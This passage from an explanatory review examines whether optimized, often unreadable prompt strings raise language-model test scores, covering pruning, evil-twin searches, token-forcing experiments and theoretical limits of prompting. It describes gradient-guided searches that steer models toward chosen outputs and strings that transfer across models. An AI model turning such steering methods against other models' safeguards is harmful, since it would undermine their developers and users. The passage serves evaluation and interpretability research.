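Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer words with random ones, both in the worked examples and in the answers that counted as correct. With ordinary prompts, the models then scored close to chance. Pruning raised the scores of some prompts well above chance, especially on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and a few did nearly as well as prompts with sensible answer words. An evaluator who tested only the unpruned versions would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task. But the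 simplest way to bring out the ability was to use sensible answer words, which requires no search.

### Word problems and multiple-choice questions

Apart from rewriting reviews, all the tasks so far have short answers from a fixed list. Evaluations of current models more often require reasoning, and a few of the published results are on tasks that require it too.

Wang and colleagues raised InstructGPT's score on MultiArith from 81.5% to 86.7% by deleting words from a longer version of the "step by step" instruction. The model scored 17.7% with no instruction and 78.7% with "Let's think step by step". After the first deletions ("this", "in a" and "way"), the longer instruction was still a normal English sentence and the model scored 85.3%, so that is the readable baseline. Deleting four more words made the instruction ungrammatical and added 1.4 points, or about eight of the 600 problems.

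TAPruning, the simpler deletion method, also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores when applied to prompts with worked solutions. The average rose from 68.0% to 77.1% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 school-level word problems in its test set, and from 75.6% to 85.0% on MAWPS, another collection of word problems. Gains of about 9 points on tasks that require several steps of reasoning are among the most impressive in this literature.

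But the starting prompts varied widely, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 9.4 points over five prompts. By the same calculation as before, the expected score for the best of five ordinary prompts is about 77% on GSM8K and 87% on MAWPS, roughly the same as the average pruned prompt. For the best of five pruned prompts, it is about 80% and 90%. The best pruned prompt therefore appears to score about 3 points higher than the best ordinary one. Pruning also made scores more consistent by bringing the weaker prompts closer to the stronger ones.

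The multiple-choice result was the opposite. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense with two options per question, and the comparison used 2,000 questions. The ordinary prompt scored 75.4% and TAPruning's version scored 75.1%. RLPrompt's five-token strings scored 85.9%, higher than PromptQuine's 82.1% with its best template.

Some or all of this gain of more than 10 points could come from leaving out worked examples rather than from the gibberish string. RLPrompt's template put the string directly before the question, while the ordinary prompt also contained examples, which may have distracted the model. The comparison has no score for the question alone. A plain instruction in the same position as the string would be a better baseline.

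### Strings combined with repeated attempts

Evaluators often keep the best of several answers, so a useful string would also have to improve on the results of that method. Wang and colleagues tested searched strings together with this method on rewriting reviews, using the same kind of combined score as *RLPrompt*. Both the search and the selection relied on an automatic scoring program.

| Model and number of answers | Ordinary prompt | Promptbreeder | PromptQuine | Gain over Promptbreeder |
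|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one answer | 4.6 | 10.2 | 33.3 | +23.1 |
| GPT-2, best of 32 | 40.8 | 45.3 | 57.9 | +12.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one answer | 54.4 | 59.1 | 61.0 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best of 32 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 72.1 | +0.3 |

Pruning the ordinary prompt raised Llama's score by 6.6 points when the model answered once. Sampling 32 answers raised it by 15.2 points without changing the prompt. With 32 answers, the unreadable prompt scored only 0.3 points higher than Promptbreeder's readable one. Its advantage on GPT-2 also shrank but remained substantial.

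Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a string adds anything to ordinary elicitation. But it covers only one task, and the program that chose the best answer used much the same measure as the final score. Picking the best of 32 answers may be much harder in a real evaluation, which would leave more room for a better prompt to help.

### Mostly gibberish prompts on GPQA

*Spurious Prompts* used newer models and a harder test, GPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. The largest model in the study was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters that Alibaba released in 2026. It also wrote the candidate prompts.

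The search began with 24 system prompts, the text a model receives before the user's question. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The program scored the rest on training questions and had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 variations on the best five. It did this for three rounds, then used separate validation questions to choose among the best candidates. The search needed only the models' answers, not their probabilities or weights.

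Most of the prompts in the study were readable but odd. The winning GPQA prompt for Qwen3.5-27B, for example, told the model that it was sorting tiles and had to find the one that fit. In another experiment, the generator had to write prompts that were 65 to 90% gibberish. One combines fragments such as "b9#yk-w3" and "~w42'r" with short English instructions to pick a mark, write no extra text, and finish with only the option letter.

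Unlike the strings that AutoPrompt and RLPrompt found, these prompts were written by a language model, which was allowed to keep about twenty ordinary English words in addition to a rule about the format of the answer. A higher score could come entirely from the English. The experimenters could have tested this by deleting only the gibberish, but they didn't report such a comparison.

The results below for the optimized prompts are averages of three runs, and differences were calculated before rounding. PromptWizard is an optimizer that writes readable prompts for a particular task.

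| Model | Best simple prompt | PromptWizard | Readable but unrelated | Mostly gibberish | Gibberish compared with best readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 27.4% | 32.2% | 29.3% | −7.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 23.7% | 31.9% | 29.3% | −10.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.6% | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 49.6% | 54.4% | 55.2% | +0.8 |

For Qwen3.5-27B, gibberish scored 14 points higher than the best simple prompt and nearly 6 points higher than PromptWizard. But the prompt about sorting tiles is also readable, and it scored 54.4%, less than 1 point below gibberish. The two smallest models did considerably worse with gibberish than with a simple prompt, though all their scores were low for a test where random guessing gets 25%.

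*Spurious Prompts* understates the simple-prompt baseline for two of the models. In its gibberish comparison, the column meant to show the best simple prompt shows Step-Back for every model. On OLMo-3-7B, Step-Back scored 25.6%, 10 points below gibberish, but another simple prompt, which has the model read the question twice, scored 34.4%.

The paper doesn't state how many GPQA questions it used for testing, but the number can be worked out from the scores. The simple prompts' scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 90 (41.1% is 37 correct). The study set aside a fifth of the questions for testing when a benchmark had no official training set, and a fifth of GPQA's main set of 448 is about 90. Qwen3.5-27B got 37 questions right with the best simple prompt, about 45 with PromptWizard, 49 with the readable unrelated prompt, and between 49 and 50 with gibberish. The gap of about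 13 questions between gibberish and the simple prompt is probably real. The gap of five between gibberish and PromptWizard could easily be luck, and the gap between gibberish and the readable unrelated prompt is less than one question.

### The developer's score and the output limit

All of these scores are far below what the model can do. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 85.5% for Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions from the same collection. The scores aren't exactly comparable because the questions differ, but that difference is unlikely to account for a gap of 30 points. Scores in this range also have independent support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, lists 82% on GPQA Diamond for Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a sibling model for which Qwen reports 84.2%.

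The most likely explanation is the length of the answers. *Spurious Prompts* allowed the models at most 256 output tokens, perhaps 200 words. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.5 writes out its thinking by default before it answers, and the card's example calls allow 32,768 to 81,920 tokens. The study doesn't specify whether thinking was on. Even with thinking off, a model will often need more than 200 words to explain its reasoning on a graduate-level chemistry question.

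Most of the simple prompts in the comparison encourage exactly that kind of explanation. They have the model make a plan, break the question into parts, or recall similar problems first. If the output stops at 256 tokens, the model may never reach the line with its final answer, and the scoring program has no answer to count as correct. For example, suppose the model is right 85% of the time when it finishes. It would score 41% if it finished only 48% of its answers:

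0.85 × 0.48 ≈ 0.41

A prompt that tells the model to give only the option letter avoids this problem. The model loses the benefit of reasoning at length, but it always answers. On this account, Qwen3.5-27B can score roughly 55% on GPQA with little or no written reasoning, and the gibberish is irrelevant.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but several other results in the study fit it. One prompt for Qwen3.5-27B was a plain-English instruction to remove all context and justification and output only the result. The search had selected it for all seven tests together, and it scored 50.8% on GPQA, well above any simple prompt. On GSM8K, the prompt that has the model recall similar problems before solving the given one scored 47.3%, which is implausibly low for a model this strong on school mathematics. A plain request to think step by step scored 83.1%, and the best readable unrelated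 prompt scored 92.0%. On OpenBookQA, where the questions are easy and need little explanation, the simple prompts scored up to 95.8%, and the unrelated prompt was no better.

MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, shows the same pattern as GPQA. Qwen3.5-27B scored 48.8% with the best simple prompt, 60.2% with PromptWizard and 67.1% with an unrelated prompt. Qwen reports 86.1% for the model.

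Cut-off answers may explain most of the gains, but not all of them. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the best unrelated prompt was an instruction to describe a scribe at work by candlelight. This should have made the model's answers longer, and so more likely to be cut off, yet accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 34.0% for the best simple prompt. *Spurious Prompts* cites earlier work arguing that rigid methods of extracting a model's answer can exaggerate how sensitive models are to prompts.

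Rerunning the same prompts with an output limit of 32,768 tokens would settle much of this. If the simple prompts then scored around 80%, the apparent gain from gibberish would have come from getting around the experimenters' own output limit. The evaluation would still have badly underestimated the model, but raising the limit would fix that without any search for strings.

### Larger and more capable models

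A gain that disappears as models improve would matter much less for safety than one that persists. Wang and colleagues ran their six classification tasks on seven models, which gives some indication of the trend. These are averages with one worked example per class, except that RLPrompt used none:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | RLPrompt | Promptbreeder | PromptQuine | PromptQuine compared with Promptbreeder |
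|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.0% | 58.7% | 50.6% | 58.6% | +8.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 49.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 66.5% | +4.0 |
| Gemma-7B-It | 61.5% | 66.0% | 67.6% | 72.2% | +4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.6% | 75.9% | +2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.6% | 67.5% | 75.8% | 77.5% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.3% | 66.6% | 75.6% | 78.7% | +3.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 72.6% | 68.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% | +2.3 |

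RLPrompt's strings lost their advantage on the newer models. They scored 14 to 18 points higher than ordinary prompts on RoBERTa-large and GPT-2, but 1.6 to 3.9 points lower on the four Llama models. One possible reason is that the newer models make much better use of worked examples, which a five-token string can't replace. RLPrompt's search may also have become less effective, since its small network and settings dated from the time of the older models.

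PromptQuine's advantage over readable prompts is smaller on the Llama models than on GPT-2, but among the Llama models it grows slightly from 8 to 70 billion parameters. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, however, more than half of the average gain comes from SNLI, where the choice of template mattered so much. On the other five tasks, the gain averages about 1 point.

This trend and the GPQA results are weak evidence about the strongest models. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the best score that Epoch AI lists on GPQA Diamond is 97%, so a better prompt could add at most three percentage points. Apart from the MultiArith comparison with InstructGPT, the experiments with AutoPrompt, RLPrompt, PromptQuine and *Spurious Prompts* described here used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. They tested classification, short questions, word problems and rewriting single sentences. None of them tested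 a searched string on an agent doing a long task with tools, or on a dangerous-capability benchmark.

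## What models read in unreadable strings

An unreadable string may work because it contains enough relevant words among the odd tokens for the model to work out the task. Or it may be an artifact, a sequence that a search happened to find and that triggers a useful response in one particular model, whatever its tokens mean. Test scores don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to evaluators because if a string works through its meaning, somebody could write a readable prompt with the same content that should do about as well, whereas an artifact may not have a readable equivalent.

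### Strings that models can translate back

One way to find out whether a string means something to a model is to have the model translate it. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, built strings for this purpose. They started with an ordinary text S, shuffled its words and scattered exclamation marks among them. A gradient-guided search then changed one token at a time to find the string x that maximizes

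Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

where M stands for the models in the search, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, and t for instructions such as a request to translate x into natural language. The sum is high when both models would write out S after reading x. In each round both models propose candidates and the search keeps the one with the best total, which works against strings that suit only one of them.

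One text was about a girl named Carly who collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14. The unreadable string for this text contains "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly". Models that had to translate such strings recovered the original word for word in 56% of cases on one test set and 66% on the other.

The main experiment gave models a string as background and then a question about it in plain English. For one test set, Duan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write short statements about fictional companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They kept 100 statements, with about two questions each. Picking out a keyword may be enough to answer these questions, so the other set consists of 100 fairly easy word problems from GSM8K, which require working out what each number refers to. Besides the two models from the search, the researchers tested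 two Llama 3 models, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Background text | Invented facts, search models | Invented facts, other models | Simple math, search models | Simple math, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with symbols | 48% | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| Searched string | 90% | 80% | 31% | 54% |

Although the shuffled text contains every word of the original, models did much worse with it than with the searched strings. On models not used in the search, the strings recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to shuffling on invented facts, and about 45% on math. The search must have added something beyond the words, probably cues about which words belong together.

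The math results are also hard to explain as a quirk of the two search models. Those models kept about 42% of their normal accuracy when they read the strings, while the other five kept about 62%. On invented facts, the search models kept more of their accuracy than the other five, 97% compared with 82%.

A searched string of this kind preserves only some of the original text's information. It adds no ability, because it replaces a text the researchers already had and can at best work as well as that text. Only Mistral scored higher with strings than with the originals, by 93% to 89% on invented facts. That difference disappeared when the background came in an earlier turn of the conversation, where Mistral scored 92% with both.

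Duan and colleagues also used the strings as training data. They took LIMA, a collection of 1,000 instructions with good answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced each one with a searched string. Models fine-tuned on this data followed ordinary instructions about as well as models fine-tuned on the readable version, winning 49.7% of direct comparisons. This result would be weak evidence by itself, because a model can learn a lot from good answers alone. But on MixEval, a mixture of question sets, Llama-3-70B scored 76.0% after training with readable instructions, 74.8% with strings, 63.1% with no instructions and 62.7% with random tokens. Smaller models showed smaller differences.

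Models can also get better at reading the strings. After fine-tuning on string versions of GSM8K problems, four models averaged 31.8% on new problems written as strings, compared with 20.6% after fine-tuning on the readable versions. The strings must have something in common that a model can learn, so they are unlikely to be separate accidents.

The strings keep many words of the original text, so they don't amount to a secret vocabulary. When Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search, the results were much worse. "Compressed" is not a good description of the strings either, because the published examples are longer than the texts they replace.

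### Strings that imitate a readable prompt

*Prompts have evil twins* compares prompts by what the model writes in response. Its measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between a readable prompt z* and a string z:

D(z*, z) = average of [log P(d | z*) − log P(d | z)]

The average is over responses d that the model writes when given z*. The divergence is zero if both prompts give every response the same probability, and it grows as typical responses to z* become less likely under z. To find an "evil twin", the researchers sampled 100 responses to z* and searched for the string that made those responses most likely.

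For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", a search on Vicuna-7B found a string that reads, apart from a few Cyrillic letters, "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect". Its divergence from the original prompt is 4.4. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the same 100 responses, was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical response to the original prompt is about 80 times less likely with the string and about 12 million times less likely with GPT-4's question. These factors accumulate over a whole response, so the difference at each token can be small.

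Across 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess produced strings closer to the original than the guess itself about 92% of the time. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens beat the guess only 54% of the time. When a search starts from readable text, parts of that text often remain visible. For example, "Name two ways to aerate soil." became "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which is still almost clear enough to answer.

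This affects how to interpret the paper's best-known result, that the strings also work on other models. The researchers sent 100 strings from Vicuna-7B to 13 other models and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how faithfully each response answered the original prompt. On Vicuna-7B itself, 71 strings earned the top rating, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and only 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. The remaining models were between 53 and 71. The researchers had optimized all of these strings from readable guesses, and they didn't test the recognizable words by themselves, so "aerate soil" might have worked as well without the rest of its string.

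A separate test on Pythia, a family of open models that differ only in size, used strings optimized from arbitrary starting tokens. Strings optimized on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was worse. *RLPrompt* had found that its strings transferred more easily from smaller models to larger ones. The two papers used different search methods and measures of success, so the effect of model size remains unclear.

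### Which tokens matter

If a string consists of meaningful words and padding, some of its tokens should matter far more than others. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that led to exactly the same continuation as one of the passages, and found 208. They then deleted tokens from each string for as long as the continuation stayed the same.

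About 73% of the strings could lose at least one token, and those strings lost 2.6 on average. So roughly a fifth of all tokens did nothing, probably because the search had to fill ten slots even when fewer were enough. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens and 24% of those kept.

Next they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers, which can't be left out but have hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually of similar meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Half of all tokens had 15 substitutes or fewer. In one string, swapping "Phoenix" for "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation, and in 59%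 of those the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one.

The last token affected the continuation most, and deleting or replacing it almost always produced a completely different one. It usually led naturally into the continuation. For example, one string contains the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, after which Pythia wrote a critic's verdict on a film. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the first word of the continuation is about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

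In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token strings that would make Vicuna and Llama 2 chat models write a chosen sentence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. Some of these strings also contained words related to the target sentence. The string for a sentence about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis, contained "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". "Wiki" and "Wikipedia" were frequent in strings for Wikipedia sentences, although neither word appeared in any of the sentences, and strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". On average, only about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and strings with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful.

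Even some of the strings that failed still conveyed the gist of their target. One target described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Its string included "Russian", "Studio", "finishing" and the German word for "second", and Vicuna-7B wrote that *Moskva* was the second and final studio album by a different Russian band.

Yet deleting or replacing a single random token made more than 70% of the working strings fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. This is roughly consistent with the finding that many tokens are padding, because if a fifth of the tokens are superfluous, a random deletion will hit a necessary one about four times out of five. Cherepanova and Zou also treated a string as working only if the model wrote the exact sentence, so a response with one wrong name counted as a failure.

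*Prompts have evil twins* used a more gradual measure and still found unreadable strings more sensitive than readable prompts. When the researchers replaced one of the first six tokens with a special token for unknown text, the model's responses generally changed more if the prompt was an unreadable twin. They concluded that even the strange tokens contribute. Rakotonirina and colleagues got more mixed results when they tried thousands of replacements instead of one.

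A larger share of tokens can be removed from readable text than from the unreadable strings. When Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same deletion procedure to the original Wikipedia passages, they could remove 61% of the tokens without changing Pythia's continuation, often leaving something like a telegram. Part of the difference arises because the passages were about four times as long as the strings. Like the strings, the passages had keywords and fillers, depended heavily on the last token, and stopped working when shuffled. Rakotonirina and colleagues infer that the strings exploit the way models process all text, but their evidence comes mainly from models without chat training. On the one instruction-tuned model they tested, OLMo-7B-Instruct, only 27% of the strings could lose even one token without changing the continuation.

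All of these searches aimed to reproduce a particular text. A string that raises a test score has to work with many questions instead, and it doesn't need to convey any specific sentence. The closest evidence on such prompts comes from Wang and colleagues, who looked at what remains after PromptQuine deletes tokens from worked examples. Many of the pruned prompts still contained the label words, which are the possible answers, such as "great" and "terrible" for reviews. The researchers checked that these words didn't come from the example questions.

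They then removed the label words from the pruned prompts, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell slightly on average. It fell much more when they removed the whole answer part of each example, including markers such as "Sentiment:". Ordinary worked examples show the same pattern. So even after PromptQuine has made a prompt ungrammatical, the prompt still works partly by showing the model what an answer looks like. There were exceptions, including some SNLI prompts that did better without the answer part.

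AutoPrompt's string for film reviews, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", also fits the idea of keywords and fillers. "Atmosphere" and "dialogue" are words expected in a review, and "totally" leads naturally into an adjective like "marvelous". This interpretation is a guess made after the fact, and people are good at finding patterns in nonsense.

### What happens inside the model

A model can represent an unreadable string differently from a readable prompt even when both have the same effect. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for evil twins on 17 open models with up to about 3 billion parameters, and on a small model they had trained on children's stories. The small model's vocabulary consisted of whole words, which made its strings easier to analyze.

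Researchers measured each token's influence by deleting it and calculating the KL divergence between the model's output with and without it. In the readable prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the full stop scored 14.8, "Tom" 7.7 and "played" 2.1. In its unreadable twin, which begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw", the full stop scored 16.2, "Bee" 2.8 and every other token less than 1. Across the models, the influential tokens were mostly nouns and punctuation in both readable and unreadable prompts.

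The twins differed more clearly in how rare their words were. In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare. The twins used tokens more evenly and included more that seldom appear in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned to handle these tokens properly, which could give them unusually strong effects during a search. If so, some of the odd words are there because of gaps in a model's training rather than their meaning.

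To compare the internal processing, they recorded the activations (the numbers each layer of the model outputs) at the last token of every prompt. They trained a simple classifier on the few activations that differed most between twins and readable prompts, and it distinguished the two with high accuracy. *Unnatural language processing* had already found that strings found by search take different paths through two OPT models than readable prompts do.

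However, these differences may not be what makes the strings work. When Melamed and colleagues set the distinguishing activations to zero, in most layers the models' predictions changed about as much for readable prompts as for their unreadable twins. The twins' effects therefore don't seem to depend on these activations more than the effects of ordinary text do.

The researchers also converted each layer's output into a prediction of the next token. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. They had to agree at the end, because the search optimized for that and the researchers discarded pairs that didn't match well. But the late convergence shows that the model processes the string differently from the original sentence through much of the network.

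Duan and colleagues found that as Llama-type models read more of the plain-English question, their internal representation of the unreadable string moved closer to that of the original text, especially at words related to the background. They take this as a sign that the question helps the model put the scattered keywords in order. Some of this convergence is unavoidable, since both inputs end with the same question.

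### Shared meaning and model-specific detail

Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. Meaning best explains why strings contain related words, why similar words can replace the important ones, and why strings built on two 7-billion-parameter models still convey information to GPT-4o. Rakotonirina and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which the strings that transferred best between models contained more English words and depended less on word order. There would be no reason to expect this if artifacts caused the transfer.

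Cherepanova and Zou also searched for strings that would make a model write a meaningless sequence of tokens. They succeeded less than 3% of the time, compared with 66% for Wikipedia sentences on Vicuna-7B. If a search could find a trigger for any text, the target's content should matter much less. It seems to be far easier to steer a model toward something it is already inclined to write.

Artifacts better explain the rare tokens, the distinct internal activations and the strings that stop working on a larger model of the same family. *Spurious Prompts* adds that its odd but readable prompts are specific to a combination of model and test, and that their wording is no closer in meaning to the task than random text is. Readable prompts can evidently work for reasons that have little to do with their meaning, though on some of those tests they may have worked simply by shortening the answers.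 Meaning clearly plays a part in other examples from the paper, where prompts about being first made models choose option A more often than the direct instruction "Always pick the first answer" did.

A string's strange appearance is poor evidence for either side. As Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue, a search tends to produce gibberish when its objective doesn't favor fluent text, so finding such a string doesn't show that the model responds better to it than to English.

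Most likely, much of the steering toward a topic, a format or a type of answer comes from associated words, while the remaining tokens adjust the result in ways that depend on the particular model. The effect of the associated words should carry over to a readable prompt, but the effect of the other tokens may not. To measure how much each contributes to higher scores, researchers could take a string that beats the readable baseline, identify its keywords by deletion and replacement, write several ordinary sentences around them, and compare the scores on a held-out test set. If the sentences did as well as the string, an evaluator would need better cues rather than gibberish. If they scored consistently lower, the difference would show how much readable prompts miss.

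## What a string can and cannot change in a fixed model

A string leaves the model's weights unchanged, whether it works through associated words or through tokens that suit one particular model. Some behavior may therefore be out of reach for every prompt, readable or not. Researchers have looked for these limits using mathematics and small models whose training they controlled completely.

### Forcing a single token

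In control theory, engineers ask which states a machine can reach under the steering available to them. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, ask the same about language models. For a text x₀ that the user can't change, they define the reachable set

R_k(x₀) = {y : the model outputs y after u + x₀, for some string u of at most k tokens}

The set contains every output that some prompt of up to k tokens would produce when placed before x₀. The model always generates the most probable next token, so each prompt leads to exactly one output.

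The experiments covered single-token outputs from Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The researchers took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. They searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the model produce that target. For prompts of four tokens or more, they mostly used greedy coordinate gradient.

When the target was the article's actual next word, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models. When the targets were the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. Targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking were much harder, and on Falcon-7b the search could force only 46% of them. But the unlikely tokens it did force did not need longer prompts than the likely ones, and a few of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. These success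 rates are lower bounds, because a failed search may have missed a prompt that works.

Bhargava and colleagues suggest that this control over unlikely tokens is a sign of untapped capabilities. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the researchers supplied each target in advance and allowed a new prompt for every passage. By contrast, a prompt that raises a test score has to work even on questions the searcher can't answer.

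A single token also carries very little information. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, so a ten-token prompt carries at most 160. Specifying an arbitrary 1,000-token answer takes 16,000 bits, which means ten-token prompts can single out only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Yu and colleagues use this kind of counting to prove that for every model and question, there are long answers that no short prompt can make likely. Almost all of those answers are nonsense. The model has to supply nearly all the content of a useful long answer, and the prompt can only guide it.

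Yu and colleagues also prove that the influence of a short prompt fades over a long answer. If the answer is long enough, its average log-probability per token is almost the same with the prompt as without it. This doesn't make short prompts useless. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of the first token of a correct 1,000-token solution from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else. The average log-probability per token rises by only

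ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0045

but the model now starts on that solution 90 times as often, and its own text can keep it on course from there. A short string can therefore matter a lot on a long task if the main difficulty is choosing the right approach. It can do much less if the model is likely to make a mistake at step 400.

Very long prompts have the opposite problem. Once a prompt is far longer than the question and answer together, the model responds almost identically to any two questions of the same length that end in the same token. The proof doesn't establish how long a prompt must be before this happens in an ordinary model. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length roughly proportional to the answer's.

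Longer strings can also do well on the questions used to find them but fail on new ones. For five-token strings and a vocabulary of 50,000, the theorem requires about 48,500 search questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a string's success rate on new questions is within 10 percentage points of its rate on the search questions. RLPrompt trained on only 64 news articles and its strings still worked on new ones, so typical cases are far better than the guarantee. For the worst case, Yu and colleagues construct a model and a task for which a string with about four tokens per ten search questions can succeed on at least 90% of those questions but at most 10% of new ones.

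### Selecting a skill and teaching one

Counting prompts doesn't show which tasks a prompt can help with. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies this question by analyzing attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each position i, an attention layer gives every position j a weight A_ij, and these weights add up to 1. The layer's output at position i, t_i, is the weighted sum of the information from all the positions j.

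Suppose we put one prompt token in front of the question, and position i gives it a share a_i of its attention. The other weights shrink by the same factor:

A′_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij

t′_i = (1 − a_i) t_i + a_i v

where v is a vector that depends only on the prompt token. For example, if a position divides its attention among three words as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prompt takes half, the words get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. The prompt can weaken what the layer takes from the question and add a push in a fixed direction, but it can't make the second word more important than the first. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine A.

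This holds exactly only in the first layer. The push changes the vectors that the next layer receives, so a prompt can alter attention patterns in later layers, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning can.

To test this in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of numbers and then tried to redirect them with prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors at every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks this method as more expressive than training vectors only at the input, which in turn is more expressive than using real tokens. If prefix-tuning fails at a task, a string of real tokens in the same position should fail too.

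The first model had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. With a trained prefix, it never sorted them in descending order, but after fine-tuning it did so with 85% accuracy.

Another model had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two. Nothing in its input indicated which task to do, so it performed each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one trained vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%, a simple example of revealing a hidden capability.

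Prefixes could also combine skills. A learned prefix got a deeper model, trained on the same four tasks, to sort the numbers and then add one to each with 93% accuracy, although the model had never seen the two tasks together. Accuracy was only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each number with a count of how often it occurs in the list. In a smaller model, a prefix scored 0% on this counting task, but a slight change to the weights reached 92% with the same number of trained values. The prefix's failure therefore wasn't due to having too few values to train.

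If large models work the same way, a big gain from a string found by search usually means the model already had the skill, or the parts of it. But Petrov and colleagues point out that large models learn very complex behavior from huge datasets, so it's unclear how far results from toy models apply. They later proved that some transformers can imitate practically any function from one sequence to another when given the right prefix, without any change in their attention patterns. The theory also may not cover strings placed after the question, as AutoPrompt's were, because the model's internal representation of those tokens depends on the question.

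### When an optimal prompt exists

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find a similar limit using probability theory. Suppose a model has trained on sequences from many tasks, without labels for which task each sequence came from. The best it can do is to infer the task from the context so far and predict accordingly:

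P(next token | context) = Σ_τ P(next token | context, τ) · P(τ | context)

where τ ranges over the tasks. A prompt works as evidence about the task, because it changes P(τ | context). If the target is a single task that training covered, some sufficiently long sequence of real tokens will make an ideal model of this kind nearly certain of it. The model then performs as well as one built for that task alone. There is no such guarantee if the target is a mixture of tasks, or if it requires behavior unlike anything in training.

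They tested this on coin flips, where they could calculate the best possible predictions. They trained small networks on flips of coins with every possible bias, then searched for a six-token prompt that would prepare a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The only tokens were heads and tails, so they could try all 64 possible prompts, and none was optimal. After h heads in n flips, the ideal prediction for heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 25% after one head in six flips and 12.5% after none, so no prompt gives exactly 20%. Six flips also leave a lot of uncertainty about the coin's bias, so a chance run of heads later on would still shift the prediction.

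A soft prompt of six trained vectors did reach the optimum. The vectors put the network into an internal state that no sequence of six flips could produce, and the network's predictions stayed stable afterward.

However, soft prompts didn't produce optimal predictions on a mixture, where each sequence came from a coin that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances of each. An optimal predictor would rule out all other coins from the start and then work out which of the two it had. A prompt made of real flips can't restrict the model to these two coins, because any flips compatible with both fit a fair coin even better. Even with 25 vectors, soft prompts only improved the predictions, while fine-tuning all the weights made them optimal. The limit may matter less for large language models, since a prompt in English can describe the two coins.

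### Soft prompts and real tokens

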